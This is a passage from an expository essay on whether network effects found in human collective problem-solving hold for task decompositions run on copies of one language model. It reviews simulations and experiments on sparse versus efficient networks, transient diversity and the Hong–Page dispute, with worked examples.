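# Do findings about human communication networks hold for task decompositions run on copies of one model?

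## The question and the terms it needs

Research on collective problem-solving studies how groups of people search for answers together. Much of it concerns the communication network, meaning who in a group sees whose work, because the network affects how widely the group searches and how good its final answer is. Developers of large language models now run one model many times and let the runs divide a hard question among themselves. These runs share every trained parameter, whereas people in a group differ in training, knowledge and habits. The findings about people may carry over to copies of one model, or they may depend on differences that the copies lack.

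*The Era of Agentic Organization* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from a system called AsyncThink. The task was to find the smallest set of points that touches every edge of a graph, given that point 0 belongs to the set. The graph had five points, numbered 0 to 4, and four edges: 0–2, 2–4, 3–4 and 1–4. One run of the model, the organizer, started on the problem and asked a second run of the same model, the worker, to explore the combinations that include point 4. Meanwhile the organizer tried points 2, 3 and 1 and arrived at a set of four points, {0, 1, 2, 3}. The worker returned {0, 4}. The organizer checked this edge by edge (point 0 touches the first edge, point 4 the other three) and gave it as the final answer. The worker found this better answer from a prompt that held some general instructions and the sub-question, but not the organizer's reasoning up to that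 point. Chi and colleagues picked the example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often splitting a question helps.

Each run of a model is an *instance*, or copy. In a *decomposition tree*, one instance splits a question into sub-questions, other instances answer these separately, and the first instance combines the answers. The instances answering sub-questions may split them further. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train a single model to act at every node of such a tree. A parent instance calls a function that starts a new instance with a stated goal and returns its result. The parent decides how many children to start, what to ask them, whether to run them at once or in turn, and how to combine their results. Some questions have sub-questions that must be answered in a fixed order. To answer one test question, the model must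 identify a ruler through an adviser whose child the ruler had harmed, then a legend through the ruler, then a film through the legend, and finally find the film's year.

The nodes pass little information to each other. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example add(square(double(2)), 1), with only the last digit kept at each step. One instance can open a child to compute square(double(2)), and that child can open another to compute double(2). The second child returns 4. The first child squares it to get 16 and returns 6, and the original instance adds 1 to get 7. Each child starts with a fresh context that holds only its sub-question, and the parent receives the answer without the working.

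*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a paper on having AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, defines decomposition formally. Its decomposition tree relies on an aggregator, a fixed procedure that returns the correct answer to a question when given the correct answers to its sub-questions. With *q* sub-questions at each node and *d* levels of splitting, the tree has *q*^*d* leaves, so three sub-questions per node and four levels give 81 leaves. The aggregator is not guaranteed to return the correct answer if any of the answers it receives are wrong, and if 81 copies with the same weakness answer the leaf questions, they may well go wrong together.

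In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised tree called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine to consult. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano meant HCH to define precisely what a person would conclude after ideal reflection. Nobody could build it, though a model trained to predict Hugh's answers could stand in for him at each node. The copies can differ in the questions they face and the answers they have received from copies further down, but none has studied anything Hugh hasn't, and all share his blind spots. People disagree about whether we can learn much about such a tree from experience with human institutions.

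Unlike HCH, trees of model instances are in ordinary use. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* that leading coding and research agents use one set of weights at every node. In the coding tool Claude Code, the model Claude can write a short program that splits a task, starts a subagent with its own context for each piece, and merges the results (Anthropic, *A harness for every task*, 2026). In Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, one orchestrator directs up to 300 subagents. Claude Code can also assign different models to different subagents, creating a *mixed-model group*, whose members do not all share the same weights.

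### Networks and hard problems

Most of the human research concerns another arrangement, the *peer network*. All its members work on the same problem, and each sees the work of the members to whom they have links. The measure that matters most is path length, the number of links on the shortest route between two members. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, give the usual formula for its average over a network *G* of *n* members:

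$$\ell(G) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{u \neq v} d(u,v)$$

Here *d*(*u*, *v*) is the path length between members *u* and *v*, and the sum runs over every ordered pair. For four people who all see one another's work, the average is 1. If the same four stand in a line and see only the work of the people next to them, it is about 1.67. A network is *efficient* if its average path is short, so that a discovery reaches everyone quickly, and *inefficient* if its average path is long. Networks with the same number of links can differ in efficiency. He and colleagues use eight networks of sixteen members, each with three links, and the average path ranges from 2.20 to 3.87 depending only on who is linked to whom.

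Path length matters because members of a group can spend their effort in two ways. *Exploration* is looking independently for a new solution, with an uncertain result. *Exploitation* is adopting or refining a good solution that someone has already found. An efficient network makes exploitation easy because members soon see good solutions, but it can also lead everyone to adopt the same solution before anyone has found a better one.

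How much harm this does depends on the problem. Researchers picture possible solutions as a landscape where height represents quality. A simple problem has a single peak, which a searcher can reach by making small improvements. A *rugged problem* has many solutions that no small change improves, though better ones exist elsewhere. Centola's review *The network science of collective intelligence* illustrates this with a standard model that represents each solution as a string of zeros and ones. If every digit counts separately, changing a particular 0 to a 1 raises the score from 3 to 4, but if a digit's value depends on its neighbour, the same change can lower the score from 1 to 0. A searcher who accepts only improvements would then stop, even if changing two digits together would raise the score.

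The claim about human groups is that spreading information slowly can preserve a variety of solutions. On rugged problems, this variety can lead the group to a better final answer than it would reach if everyone saw every success at once.

Researchers dispute the claim, which goes back to a simulation by Lazer and Friedman. Centola judged in 2022 that later work supports it for complex tasks. But according to He and colleagues, Mason and Watts ran an experiment with groups of sixteen people and found that those in networks with shorter paths earned more, even on complex landscapes. Mason and Watts attribute the contrast to their participants copying only partly and with errors, which preserved some variety even where information spread quickly.

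Even a settled result about peer networks would not apply directly to a decomposition tree, because the two arrangements have different shapes. Centola lists four conditions for the theory:

- Members choose, round after round, between searching on and copying.
- They can copy only the members to whom they have links.
- They can see how well those members' solutions perform.
- They cannot see which solutions are popular or successful in the group as a whole.

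Two children in a tree usually have different sub-questions, and information passes between them only through their parent. An instance asked to double 2 gains nothing by copying a neighbour's solution to a different sub-question. Slowing the spread of information would not help preserve a variety of solutions in this case, because the instances are not working on a shared problem.

A decomposition resembles a peer network again when a parent gives several children the same question. In *ODSA* (2026), an orchestrator directs fresh calls to one model, and each worker writes a candidate solution to the whole problem. The worker receives only the problem and the orchestrator's instruction, but the orchestrator can refer to earlier candidates in later instructions, so information about one attempt can reach the next. Anthropic describes a tournament in which several agents attempt one task by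 different approaches and a judging agent compares the results in pairs. In such arrangements, copies might converge too early, much as people can, and it then matters how much the copies differ at the start.

### Lasting and situational differences

Members of a group can differ in two ways. *Lasting differences* are ones that members bring with them and keep, such as knowledge, training, prior beliefs and habits of problem-solving. *Situational differences* come from members' starting points, the information they have seen, their history in the task, or a random draw. If two members traded places, so that each got the other's information, history and starting point, only the lasting differences would move with them.

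A cardiologist and an infectious disease specialist reading the same chart will notice different things, and will do so again with the next patient, so the difference between them is lasting. Two cardiologists with much the same training may disagree because only one of them has seen a blood test. Their difference is situational, and it may disappear once they share the result.

For model instances, a lasting difference requires different weights. Instances of two companies' models, for example, differ in training whatever question they are given. Situational differences can arise even between copies of one model. In a debugging workflow that Anthropic describes, separate agents form hypotheses from the logs, the files and the data. Even if all the agents run on one model, their hypotheses may diverge because they are working from different evidence.

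The point can be put in a formula. Write θ for the model's weights and *c* for everything in an instance's context, that is, all the text and other material that it has to work from. The answer *A* of instance *i* is then a random draw from a distribution that these two fix:

$$A_i \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c_i)$$

Two instances of one model have the same weights, θ, and so the same knowledge and tendencies stored in them. They can differ in their input, which includes the question, the evidence, the instructions and any role that a designer assigns. They can also differ in their history, meaning what they have done, received and read earlier in the task. Finally, they can differ by chance, because a model ordinarily picks each next word at random from a range of likely ones, and an early difference in wording can change the rest of an answer. Given the same context, their outputs are separate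 draws from the same distribution.

History works differently in people and in model instances. Experience changes a person, but it changes an instance only through the text in its context, at least in systems that don't train the model while they work. In the experiment by He and colleagues, every round was a new call to the model, so the program had to supply the whole record of earlier choices and payoffs each time for the model to have any information about them.

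Chance can add very little variation between copies of one model. An experiment by He and colleagues placed sixteen instances of one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on a grid of 101 by 101 cells and asked each to pick a cell, with payoffs hidden. In the first round no instance had any observations, and the prompts differed only in the numbers that labelled the agent and its neighbours. Across 480 games the instances made 7,680 first choices, and 7,677 of them were the exact centre of the grid. The choices could have differed, but the model's distribution had nearly all its probability on that cell. The result covers only one model and one prompt template, but it is still a reason not to treat sixteen instances as sixteen independent searchers.

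The distinction between lasting and situational differences is sometimes unclear. An instruction to act as a sceptic can stay in an instance's context for a whole task and affect every answer. It is still situational by the test of trading places, because another copy given the same text would take on the same role. A cardiologist's training also began as cases seen and books read, but years of practice have changed what the cardiologist knows and notices. A paragraph of instructions can only draw on what the model's weights already contain. That may be enough for some purposes, since a model trained on the writing of cardiologists and infectious-disease specialists has learned from both.

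Anthropic reports that Claude tends to prefer its own results when asked to check them, and recommends separate subagents with their own contexts as a remedy. A fresh context removes any part of the preference that comes from having just written the answer, but a second instance of the same model will share any part that comes from the weights. In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) find that many network effects known from people also appear among language-model agents. They also warn that designers can clone such agents at will, and that a few near-duplicates multiplied across a network can destroy its diversity without being noticed, a danger for which they see no parallel in human groups.

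### Three questions

Whether the human findings hold for trees of copies depends on the answers to three narrower questions.

1. Which effects of communication networks need members with lasting differences? If different starting points or random draws are enough to produce an effect, copies of one model can in principle show it too. An effect that depends on differences in training is out of reach for them unless something else takes the place of those differences.

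2. How alike are instances of one model in practice? Shared weights do not force identical answers, and copies that word their answers differently may still make the same mistakes. For a group that pools its answers, the important quantity is *error correlation*, the degree to which two answerers are wrong on the same questions beyond what chance would produce.

3. Does added variation do the work of real difference? Designers can make sampling more random, reword the prompt or assign roles. An instance in the role of a sceptic might search where the others do not, or it might reach the same conclusion in a more doubtful tone.

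## Simulations: which network effects need members who differ

In a simulation, the programmer decides exactly how the members of a group, called agents, differ. Simulations can therefore test whether a network effect needs lasting differences between agents.

Lazer and Friedman's *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), which began the dispute about efficient networks, gave all agents the same rule. Every agent holds one solution to the same problem and in each round looks at the solutions of the agents it is linked to. If any scores higher than its own, it copies the best one. Otherwise it tries one small random change and keeps it only if the score rises. The agents differ in their random starting solutions and in the changes they try. Efficient networks did best on simple problems. On rugged problems, they improved faster at first, but inefficient networks ended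 with better solutions.

### An example with four agents

Suppose that ten positions in a row have these payoffs:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 50 |

Four agents, A, B, C and D, start at positions 2, 3, 5 and 7. All four follow the same rule and move at the same time. If any of an agent's contacts has a position that scores higher than its own, the agent copies the best one. Otherwise, it checks the positions on either side of its own and moves one step if that raises its score.

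If all the agents can see each other, then A, C and D copy B at once, because B's position, 3, scores 40 and no other agent has more than 30. Positions 2 and 4 both score less than 40, so the group stays at position 3 permanently.

Now suppose the agents form a chain, A–B–C–D, and each sees only the agents next to it. D sees only C, whose position pays 20. D therefore has nothing to copy and steps to position 8, which pays 60. By the time C has copied B, D has a better position than either of them, and D's discovery travels back along the chain:

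| After round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

All four end at position 9 with a payoff of 100. The chain helped by hiding B's position from D for one round, but one round would not always be enough. If D could test only one randomly chosen adjacent position per round, it would have an even chance of trying position 6 first and staying at 7. By then C would have moved to position 3, so D would copy C in the next round and the chain would also end with a payoff of 40.

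If all four agents start at position 5, the network makes no difference. Each steps to position 4 and then to position 3, and both networks end at 40. A chain can preserve variety only if the agents start with some. The sixteen instances in the experiment by He and colleagues were in much the same situation, because nearly all of them opened at the centre of the grid.

### Group size and the number of links

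Fontanari and Rodrigues (2015), in *Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems*, studied larger groups of agents that share one rule. They used a standard family of artificial problems, the NK model, in which a solution is a string of *N* zeros and ones. Each digit contributes an amount that depends on its own value and on the *K* digits to its right, counting on from the first digit when the string runs out. The score is the average contribution:

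$$\Phi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i(x_i, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_{i+K})$$

The program draws the possible contributions at random beforehand. For instance, with four digits and *K* = 2, the digits of the string 0110 might contribute 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, for a score of 0.275. When *K* is 0, the digits don't affect one another and the landscape has a single peak. Raising *K* makes the landscape more rugged.

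The agents start from random strings. With probability *p*, an agent changes one digit to match the best agent it can see. Otherwise it flips a digit at random, even if that lowers its score. The search ends when any agent reaches the highest peak, and the total work is the number of agents multiplied by the number of rounds.

Fontanari and Rodrigues ran the search on a rugged problem with twelve binary digits, which has 4,096 possible strings and 52 lower peaks. With *p* at 0.5, groups of fewer than ten agents did best when everyone saw everyone. Groups of between 20 and 2,000 agents with more than about fifteen links each did much worse than the same number of agents working alone, and removing links helped them greatly. A small, fully connected group needed the least computation. Agents that share one rule can thus gain or lose from dense links, depending on the number of agents.

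Path length mattered less than the number of links. Fontanari and Rodrigues gave 200 agents roughly fourteen or fifteen links each and arranged them in a ring, in a random network or in four loosely connected communities. The random network's many long-range links carry information quickly, yet the three arrangements performed about equally well unless copying was very frequent. At *p* = 0.58, only the random networks failed to find the highest peak. In this model, path length had an effect only when the group was already close to getting trapped.

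They also tested a star, in which every other agent is linked only to one central agent. A decomposition has a similar shape when a parent gives all its children the same question and passes on the best attempt. On the rugged problem, the star did well with small groups but failed with more than about thirty agents. Once the central agent reached a lower peak, the others quickly followed.

### Scientists choosing what to test

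In models of scientific communities, agents face a different problem and must learn from uncertain results how good each option is. Zollman (2007) found that a community of simulated scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, but it then takes longer to settle on an answer.

The scientists choose between options with unknown success rates, such as two treatments for a disease. In each round every scientist uses the treatment that currently looks better and updates on its own results and those of its contacts. A treatment that nobody uses produces no new evidence. If early bad luck makes the better treatment look worse, and everyone hears about it, the whole community may drop that treatment and never discover the mistake.

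Something like this happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria living in the stomach. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and it received little attention for more than twenty years.

In a later version of the model, two numbers, α and β, describe a scientist's belief about a treatment. The expected success rate is α/(α + β), and after *s* successes in *n* trials it becomes

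$$\frac{\alpha + s}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

Larger starting values of α and β make a scientist harder to persuade. Eight successes in twelve trials raise an estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 if both values start at 4, but only to about 0.52 if both start at 40. When the program drew the starting values between 0 and 4, scientists in a ring agreed on the better treatment more often than scientists who all saw one another's results. When it drew them from a range reaching several thousand, the fully connected group did best. Its members were stubborn enough to keep testing both treatments, and they needed all the evidence to change their minds. Stubborn scientists in a ring often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

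All these scientists learn by the same rule, but they begin with different priors. Copies of one model would share whatever priors their weights contain. If simulated scientists had the same priors and saw all the same results, they would hold the same beliefs in every round and, barring ties, always choose the same treatment. In a ring, they would see different results, so their beliefs could still diverge by chance. But they would all start by testing the same treatment, and no one would try the other unless results were bad enough to make them switch. Limiting communication can therefore help identical scientists somewhat, though there is less variety to preserve.

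### The copying rule and transient diversity

Whether an efficient network helps also depends on how its members copy. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, compared agents that copy their best-performing contact with agents that copy the most common solution among their contacts. Inefficient networks did better when agents copied the best performer, and efficient networks did better when they copied the most common solution. On complex tasks, the most successful groups copied the most common solution in a small sample of other agents. An agent searched alone if its sample had no majority, so copying began only after several agents had reached the same solution.

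The example of four agents on ten positions shows how this can protect a discovery. Suppose all four see one another, but each copies a position only if at least two of its contacts hold it and its payoff is higher than the agent's own. At the start no two agents share a position, so all of them search alone. D moves to position 8 and then to position 9, where it finds the payoff of 100 that the fully connected group missed when everyone copied the best performer. The other three gather at position 3. The discovery doesn't spread because only one agent holds it, and the average payoff is 55. That would be a poor result for a group that must agree, but a parent choosing the best of four answers would get the 100.

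*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) argues that sparse networks and cautious copying both work by prolonging *transient diversity*, a variety of solutions that lasts long enough for the group to search well and then fades as the group agrees. Without enough variety, the group settles on the first decent solution, but if the variety never fades, the group can't agree, as happened with the stubborn scientists in a ring.

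Many of the mechanisms that Smaldino and colleagues review need no lasting differences between agents. Agents can communicate less often, refuse to switch unless another solution is much better than their own, or copy with errors. In one NK simulation, an agent that copied a solution kept some of its own digits by mistake. Final solutions were better at higher error rates, up to 50 per cent, the highest rate tested.

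In another model, agents combine ingredients into potions, and a successful potion becomes an ingredient for later ones. If everyone shares every discovery immediately, the population tends to follow one line of development. Small groups that meet only occasionally can follow different lines, depending on what they happen to try, and later combine their discoveries. Members of different groups thus come to differ in their histories of discovery.

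The benefits of these mechanisms aren't additive. According to Smaldino and colleagues, several studies find that efficient networks are preferable once something else maintains diversity. All the mechanisms also take time, which is wasted on an easy problem. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, similarly argues that in models of scientists and of rugged landscapes, diversity adds little on easy problems because individuals are likely to find the answer without help.

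Most of these models also assume that agents can compare any two solutions and agree on which is better. That is reasonable for a program with a test suite, but much less so for a question of strategy or ethics. Copies of one model may easily agree on a ranking and still be wrong. In *Diversity and Social Network Structure in Collective Decision Making*, Dionne, Sayama and Yammarino (2013) simulated groups that differed in how consistently their members understood a problem. Consistent groups tended to produce better ideas and to agree more readily, but only if their shared understanding was free of bias. Copies of one model already understand a problem consistently, but they also share any bias the model has.

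### Groups whose members differ

In several simulations, researchers gave agents lasting differences and measured the effects. Fontanari (2016), in *When more of the same is better*, extended the imitation model by letting agents differ in how often they copy. In one group, every agent copied half the time. In the others, the average was the same, but individual agents ranged from never copying to always copying. All the groups were fully connected.

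On a rugged problem, large groups of identical agents easily got trapped on lower peaks. Using a mix of different agents largely solved this, and for some group sizes it cut the search effort more than tenfold. But when Fontanari compared each type of group at its best size, the identical agents needed less effort. Their best size was about one agent per digit, so that the group held one leading solution and variants that differed from it by one or two digits. Fontanari adds that removing links avoids the trap more efficiently than mixing agents does. A designer with only identical agents could therefore use fewer of them or give them fewer links.

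Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan (2024) varied agents' skills in *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* and found a compatible result. Diverse skills consistently made groups worse on simple tasks. On complex tasks, groups with uniform skills did better in sparse networks and those with diverse skills did better in dense ones. Copies of one model working in a dense network would miss this benefit of diversity.

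The placement of agents in the network also matters. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) distinguishes diversity of ability from diversity of knowledge. Agents with different abilities did best when mixed together. Agents with different knowledge did best in the long run when neighbours had similar knowledge, because each cluster then kept its own ideas and the network as a whole stayed diverse. A designer can give copies of one model different documents and group copies with similar documents together, but giving them different abilities is harder.

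Differences matter most in models where members do more than copy. In *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025), agents can also collaborate, drawing on their different perspectives to reach solutions that would otherwise be inaccessible. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same agents working independently. Inefficient networks were best when agents mostly copied, but the ranking reversed when they mostly collaborated. Agents in highly connected networks could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later. Dense links help here by putting different perspectives in contact, so agents that all saw a problem the same way would gain little from that contact.

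### The dispute over Hong and Page

The best-known argument for members who differ comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, solutions lie on a circle and have random values. Each agent has a heuristic, a short list of step lengths. An agent with the list 1, 4, 7 checks one, four and seven steps clockwise from the current solution and moves if it finds a higher value. When no step on its list helps, the next agent continues from the same point. Hong and Page found that teams with diverse heuristics could beat teams of the best individual performers, even when the diverse agents were only middling on their own.

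A different heuristic can help a group whose members have all settled on the same solution. When the four agents in the earlier example are all stuck at position 3, adding more agents that check one step either way doesn't help. A single agent that checks positions six steps away finds position 9 immediately, and the others can copy it.

Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, a random team outperforms a team of the best agents. The theorem assumes that no heuristic always finds the best solution, that for every inferior solution some heuristic leads to an improvement, and that one heuristic is better on average than all the others. A very large pool of agents contains many with that one heuristic, so a team of the pool's top performers consists entirely of copies of one agent and gets stuck wherever that agent does. A large enough random team almost certainly has, for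 every inferior solution, a member that can improve on it, so the team reaches the best solution.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both results in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found a technical flaw in the theorem, which an added condition repairs, and objected that its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. Under those assumptions, the random team is sure to have someone who can help at every point, while the "best" team is one agent repeated. She thought the simulation's result came from choosing team members at random and had little to do with diversity.

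The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that random choice helps because it gives the team different heuristics. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues showed in another 2019 paper that the result depends on the landscape. Hong and Page gave neighbouring points unrelated values, so an agent that did well on one landscape had no particular advantage on the next. On smoother landscapes, ability carried over better, and teams of the best performers could beat random teams.

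Thompson's criticism weakens the theorem as an argument that diversity generally matters more than ability. The difficulty for copies remains, because the theorem's team of top performers is a team of copies. When an agent with a fixed heuristic gets stuck, a second agent with the same heuristic is stuck too, whatever network connects them.

### What identical agents can and cannot show

The simulations support the following division. Here, "identical" agents have the same rule, skills and priors, but their starting points, information and luck may differ.

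| Effect | What has to differ | Possible with identical agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient networks do better on simple problems | Starting points or luck | Yes |
| Sparse networks lead to better final solutions on rugged problems | Starting points or luck | Yes |
| Copying the most frequent solution makes efficient networks better | Starting points or luck | Yes |
| Copying errors, reluctance to switch and occasional contact preserve variety | Starting points, history or luck | Yes |
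| Limited communication keeps scientists testing both options | Priors or early results | In part |
| Mixing frequent and rare copiers frees large groups from lower peaks | Readiness to copy | No, though fewer links can do the same job |
| Dense networks make good use of diverse skills or perspectives | Skills or perspectives | No |
| A team improves solutions at which its best member gets stuck | Heuristics | No |

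Some of the answers in the last three rows are less final for language models. A simulated agent has only the rule its programmer gave it, whereas a model may have learned many ways to approach a problem. A designer could prompt one instance to copy readily and another to work alone, and random sampling could lead two instances to try different methods. A situational difference could then replace a lasting one, provided that the model already contains the methods and the instances actually use different ones.

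## Experiments on human groups

Unlike simulated agents, people decide for themselves how to copy and search. Experiments on human groups have led to opposite conclusions about whether efficient networks help on rugged problems.

### Evidence for slower communication

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, asked people to guess numbers and scored each guess. Participants could see the guesses and scores of their neighbours in the network. In one experiment, two solutions were equally good, but members of a group still tended to settle on the same one. In two others, networks with local cliques did better when the problem rewarded broad search, and networks with more long-range links did better when it did not.

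In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran an experiment closely modeled on Lazer and Friedman's simulation. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics and ran eight trials, in each of which two groups worked on the same problem at the same time. One group formed an efficient network, in which members could draw on the whole group's solutions, though the screen showed only the top four. The other formed a ring network, in which each member saw only the solutions of the two nearest people on each side. Seven trials used groups of ten and one used groups of twenty. The average path length was 1 in the efficient networks, 1.67 in the rings of ten and 2.89 in the ring of twenty.

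Participants chose which variables to include in a statistical model, such as one that predicts a company's weekly sales. Fourteen candidate variables gave 2^14 = 16,384 possible models. The variables carried overlapping information, so adding one could raise or lower a model's score depending on which others were already included. *The Network Structure Of Collective Innovation* (Brackbill, 2017), a dissertation on the same project, reports between 9 and 16 peaks in each problem's landscape. In each of fifteen rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable or copy a neighbour's whole model. If the new model scored worse than the old one, the software restored the old one.

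The inefficient networks won all eight trials. Their best models were on average 20 per cent better, and in four trials they found the best possible model, which no efficient network did. If the network made no difference, each trial would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all eight going the same way would be 2/2^8, or about 0.8 per cent.

The efficient networks led at first. After one round, their average model was 69 per cent better than that of the rings, because 64 per cent of their members had copied the best one available. Most of the group was then searching in the same place. People in the two kinds of network explored equally often, but those in the rings started from more varied models and found 36 per cent more distinct solutions.

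These results are strong evidence that Lazer and Friedman's mechanism works when people do the searching. They are weaker evidence about how people search without constraints, because the software made participants follow much of the simulated agents' rule. Participants could not temporarily accept a worse model to try to reach a better one, or copy only part of a neighbour's model.

Groups can also slow communication by pausing it. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, gave groups of three the travelling salesperson problem, which means finding the shortest route through every city on a map. Group members saw one another's routes constantly, intermittently or never, depending on the group. Constant contact raised the average quality of the routes but reduced exploration, so the best route found was worse. People without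 contact often found the shortest route, but their average was lower. Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route about as often as people without contact, and also had a high average. Their routes improved most in rounds of contact that followed a period apart.

Bernstein and colleagues also let some participants save their best route and reload it later. This had much the same effect as constant contact, raising the average and reducing exploration. A person's own earlier success can narrow a search just as a neighbour's can. The same may be true of a model instance that has its best earlier attempt in its context.

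Separation also helps people who build new solutions from old ones, as it helped the simulated agents that mixed potions. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found that partially connected groups of people developed more complex innovations than fully connected ones.

### Imperfect copying

*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) found the opposite in 256 web-based experiments with groups of sixteen. In the game, Wildcat Wells, participants searched a desert map for the best place to drill for oil. The landscape had several peaks and other features that researchers expected to favour inefficient networks, but efficient networks did better. Groups that shared information also did better than people who searched independently, because good solutions could spread.

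Mason and Watts explain the result by how individuals chose between exploring and copying, which depended on the network, strategic considerations and how much more the highest peak was worth than the others. Brackbill adds that players rarely copied a neighbour's exact location and tended to drill nearby instead. Drilling nearby uses the neighbour's discovery while also testing a new point, so an efficient network can spread discoveries without everyone drilling in the same spot.

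The four agents on ten positions from the previous section show how much this can matter. When all the agents saw one another and always copied the best position, D left position 7 just before it would have found the payoff of 100 two steps away, and the group ended at 40. Suppose instead that an agent that sees a better position ignores it with probability *f* and searches on its own for that round. With probability *f*, D now steps to position 8, which is the best position anyone holds, and finds position 9 in the next round. The expected value of the group's best payoff is

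$$40(1-f) + 100f = 40 + 60f$$

The chain reaches 100 whatever the value of *f*, so its advantage is 60 when everyone copies faithfully and 45 when *f* is a quarter. When *f* is 1, nobody copies, so the network makes no difference.

Brackbill found something similar on a larger scale. In his efficient networks, about 25 per cent of members failed to copy the group's best model in the round after someone found it. When he simulated the contest with different failure rates, the advantage of inefficient networks shrank gradually as the rate rose, though at 25 per cent they still found the better top solution in most runs. In large simulated groups, efficient networks had the better average solution at that rate, because a good solution could reach more people in fifteen rounds.

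Players of Wildcat Wells could also jump to any part of the map, which might have kept them from getting stuck on a low peak. This seems to matter less, though the evidence is only one trial with twenty people. Brackbill let participants change several variables at once, and they did so in 38 per cent of their explorations. These attempts succeeded only about half as often as single changes, and the inefficient network still did better than the efficient one.

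*Learning along with others* reports several experiments in which people tended to copy solutions that were common or becoming more common, that scored highly, or that resembled their own. They also copied more in the early rounds. In simulations by Barkoczi and Galesic, copying high scorers and copying common solutions favoured opposite kinds of network, so a group that does both could do better with either kind. A preference for solutions like one's own should slow convergence, because people who start far apart are less inclined to copy each other.

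Drilling near a neighbour's well partly resembles the collaboration that Akçakır and colleagues simulated. In their model, one round of collaboration before copying began was enough for a fully connected network to beat a chain on both best and average payoff.

Imperfect copying is the leading explanation of the conflict, and the simulations show that it could produce the result. But the oil game and the data science contest differ in several ways. The oil game has a two-dimensional map, while the contest has a choice among up to fourteen variables, and the contest's software steered people towards copying whenever a neighbour had a better model. To isolate the cause, an experimenter would have to keep the task the same and vary only how accurately people can copy.

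### Facts and theories

In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) argue that the earlier studies do not conflict if one compares their networks by *clustering*, the extent to which a person's contacts are also linked to each other. On their reading, both Lazer and Friedman's agents and the players in the oil game explored less in clustered networks.

Their own experiment separated the search for facts from the search for theories. Groups of sixteen had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out a fictional terrorist attack, on what target, in which country and when. Everyone started with two clues and could search a database of about 70 to 80 facts by keyword once a minute. Participants could pass clues to their neighbours and see the answers their neighbours had entered. Each participant earned 15 cents a minute for each of the four questions they currently had right.

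The 51 runs used four networks. The "caveman" network had four tightly linked groups of four, with a few links between groups. The hierarchy had the same kind of groups around a centre. The rewired caveman replaced some links within groups with shortcuts across the network. In the ring, each person had only two neighbours. The last two columns below compare each network with the caveman, whose sixteen members together earned about $3.92 a minute in a first run on the first problem set. "Within chance" marks differences that were not statistically significant.

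| Network | Average path | Clustering (0 to 1) | Distinct theories per run | Group's pay per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveman | 2.47 | 0.67 | baseline | baseline |
| Hierarchy | 2.81 | 0.73 | 0.4 more (within chance) | 26 cents less (within chance) |
| Rewired caveman | 1.99 | 0.30 | 6.2 more | 36 cents less |
| Ring | 4.00 | 0 | 6.2 more | 66 cents less |

People in clusters knew what their neighbours had already found, so they duplicated less work. On the first problem set, the members of a caveman group found each distinct fact about four times between them, compared with nearly five times in a ring. But people in clusters also knew one another's theories and copied them more. Among people who copied, those in clustered positions were more likely to copy a wrong answer.

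Brackbill counts this experiment as support for inefficient networks, but the figures don't fit that well. The ring network had by far the longest paths and earned the least, while the rewired caveman network had the shortest paths and also earned less than the caveman network. Clustering fits the earnings better, though the ring may also have earned less because it had fewer links.

The clustered networks did best because this task rewarded finding facts. Shore and colleagues note that a variety of theories could matter more on other problems, and they suggest that people who gather information should share raw facts within a cluster but keep their theories to themselves. The designer of a decomposition tree can arrange this directly by having the parent give each child a different part of the evidence and withhold the other children's conclusions.

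### What differed between the participants

Shore and colleagues, Brackbill and Centola and Bernstein and colleagues all assigned participants to their conditions at random. Differences in skill and knowledge therefore balance out on average, and they can't explain why one network beat another. Every group still contained people who differed, however. Write *D* for the amount of lasting difference among a group's members and *Q* for the quality of its final solution. The experiments estimate the effect of the network,

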